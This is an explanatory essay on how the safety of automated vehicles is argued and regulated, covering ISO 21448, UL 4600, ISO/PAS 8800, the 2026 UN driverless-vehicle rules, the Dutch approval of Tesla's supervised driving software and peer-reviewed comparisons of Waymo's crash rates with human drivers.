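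The safety standard ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. A person pushing a bicycle across a road is a known hazard, so engineers can test it directly. A pickup towed backwards at an angle was an unknown hazard until Waymo's cars hit one. The developer has to make the known hazards acceptably safe and search for unknown ones until it has good reason to think few remain.

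A rule from statistics, the Good–Turing estimate, gives a rough idea of how many remain:

chance that the next encounter is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ total encounters

If test drives have recorded 2,000 unusual encounters and 300 kinds of object have appeared only once, about 15% of the next unusual encounters will involve a new kind of object, so the developer has not finished searching.

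UL 4600, first published in 2020, sets out how to build a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It contains long lists of hazards and weaknesses that the developer has to address in the argument, and it requires an independent assessment, but it sets no road test or maximum crash rate. The developer also has to define measurements that would reveal a false assumption once the cars are in use. If the argument relies on the detector missing fewer than one cyclist in 10,000, the developer has to keep checking that rate on the road.

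ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies the same approach to the machine-learning parts of a vehicle. Developers who follow it state what the training and test data must cover, show that the data covers it, and keep monitoring the model after release. For a bicycle detector, they might specify how many bicycles the data should show from the side, at night, lying down or without a rider.

These standards address errors in recognition and planning much better than an accuracy score does. Their weakness is that a company writes its own safety case. The document can be long and well organised and still omit the hazard that matters, and an assessor who sees only what the company provides may not notice. Uber had no safety case before the Tempe crash, and one would have helped only if it had included what Uber's operators already knew, that people crossed the road away from crosswalks.

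### The new UN rules

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. They largely follow the safety-case approach. The vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs has a report of a March session that describes the drafts as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail tests.

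GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a manufacturer's main duties. It must run a safety management system, test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and document a safety case for the whole driving task. Once the cars are in use, it must monitor them and report on them. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that auditors must check the management system, that simulation tools must meet credibility criteria, and that each car must store safety-relevant data. This data helps investigators find causes. They could explain the Tempe crash only because the car had logged its labels and predicted paths.

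The January draft required a system to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, because average crash rates include drunk, tired and distracted people. It is also hard to measure, because nobody records the crash rate of careful drivers separately.

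In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed that manufacturers explain how they apply the phrase. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) describes the approaches this would allow. A manufacturer could compare its system with a model of a reference driver, for example one who takes a set time to react, or define how a good driver is expected to behave and check whether the system does so. Two companies could then meet the same standard in different ways, and a regulator would struggle to tell which car is safer.

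The forum adopted identical rules under two treaties. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries in a 1958 agreement will accept one another's approvals, while the United States, Canada and China voted to add the rules to a 1998 agreement that doesn't provide for this. An official of the working group expected the rules to take effect in January 2027. They don't cover systems that a human driver must supervise, such as Tesla's software in Europe.

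### Tesla's approval in Europe

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's supervised driving software on 10 April 2026. In Europe, an authority has to approve the system first, while in the United States manufacturers certify their own cars and the regulator checks afterwards.

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, over 1,000 test runs, and data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe. It also states that nearly 40,000 Teslas had since driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents".

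RDW doesn't define "relevant incident". If the phrase covers every serious crash, the 3/n rule puts the rate below one per 8 million kilometres. That is useful evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about deaths. At the American rate used by Kalra and Paddock, a death occurs about once in 148 million kilometres, so the Dutch record would be consistent with a death rate 18 times as high. The record also covers the car and an attentive driver together, so it can't show how often the software would have failed if nobody had been watching.

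RDW compared test cars running the software with recent Teslas that lacked it, which is sensible because the cars are similar in age and build. But test drivers may supervise more carefully than ordinary owners, which would make the software look safer than it will be when customers use it.

Tesla had offered regulators a much weaker comparison. According to a Reuters review of the correspondence, summarised in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026), Tesla claimed that cars using the software travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver. Traffic-safety researchers told Reuters that comparisons like this were invalid. One problem is that the average American car is older than a Tesla and lacks much of its safety equipment. RDW says it checked how Tesla had collected the data, reviewed the statistics itself and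 did not rely on the company alone.

RDW's safety claim became more modest. When it announced the approval, RDW called the system safer than other driver assistance systems because it continuously monitors the driver. By June, it called the system "at least as safe". The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, had already challenged the agency in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), objecting to assisted driving that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel while the car starts manoeuvres by itself.

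As a condition of the approval, RDW requires Tesla to report every month instead of once a year after the cars are on the road. After pressure from France, Germany and others, Tesla also tightened its monitoring of drivers and now lets them set the car to exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, down from 50%. It renamed the product Tesla Assisted Driving.

The lower speed margin helps only if the car uses the right limit. In a 30 km/h zone, the margin reduces the highest setting from 45 km/h to 33 km/h. But a car that wrongly applies a 50 km/h limit there could still drive at 55 km/h.

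EU-wide approval depends on the member states, which were due to meet on 15 December 2026. At least 15 of the 27, representing at least 65% of the population, have to agree. The software was already available in twelve countries with about 29% of the population, according to ClubAlfa's *Tesla, l'Italia ha già detto sì alla guida autonoma*. Adding France and Germany would make 14 countries and 62.4%, so Tesla would need at least one more. Germany had promised its support, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*, and France followed on 4 December. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that a rejection would also cancel the national approvals.

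France asked for closer monitoring of the system on its own roads as well. That seems wise, because 24 million kilometres is a short record and French signs and streets differ from Dutch ones.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo's crash record is the strongest reason to think that a driverless car can be shown to be safe. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, covers Waymo's driving without a human at the wheel up to January 2025. It compares Waymo's crashes, taken from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA, with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same cities and on similar types of road.

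| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Injury to a cyclist | 82% lower |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 92% lower |
| Injury in a collision between vehicles at a junction | 96% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 85% lower |

The researchers divided crashes into eleven types and found none in which Waymo did significantly worse than human drivers. These results include the effects of every recognition error the cars made, so they are better evidence of how safe the cars are than any test of a detector. A system can misread some objects and still injure far fewer people than human drivers do, because its driving is never impaired by alcohol or phones, and because a planner can often choose a safe action despite a wrong label.

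One objection to the study is that its researchers work for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage data. Another is that it raised the injury rate for human drivers to allow for crashes not reported to the police, using NHTSA's estimate that about 32% go unreported. That correction is reasonable but uncertain. Without it, the 82% reduction for cyclists would shrink to about 74%, which is still large.

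Some critics object to the comparison with average drivers in average cars. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024) partly addresses this objection. In the study, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found 90% fewer injury claims than for human drivers of recent models. Unlike crash counts, liability claims also reflect who was at fault. But some drivers of recent cars are still drunk or distracted. The injury rate of careful drivers is unknown, but if it were half the average, an 82% reduction compared with average drivers would be a 64% reduction compared with careful ones.

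The IEEE Spectrum essay is harsher, claiming that self-driving cars have about twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers. It covers the industry in general up to about 2023, when Cruise was still operating, and gives no source for the figure. Kusano and colleagues counted only crashes with an injury or a deployed airbag, so their results don't rule out Waymo's cars having more minor bumps from behind.

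The objection about deaths is harder to answer. Waymo reports 91% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death over 127 million miles up to September 2025. At the death rate Kalra and Paddock used, average drivers would have had about 1.4 deaths over that distance. Zero, one or two deaths would therefore be unsurprising whether the car was as safe as a human driver, considerably safer or considerably more dangerous. Fewer serious injuries are good but indirect evidence that deaths will be rarer too.

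The results also apply only to the conditions Waymo drove in, which were mostly city streets that the company had mapped, with remote staff available to help. They don't show how the cars would perform in snow or on unmapped roads, or how another company's cars, with different sensors and software, would perform.

Crash rates also leave out some dangerous errors. A car that passes a stopped school bus or enters a closed lane appears in the figures only if it then crashes. Regulators were right to act on such near misses by Waymo's cars, because waiting for enough injuries to change the statistics would have meant allowing those injuries to happen.
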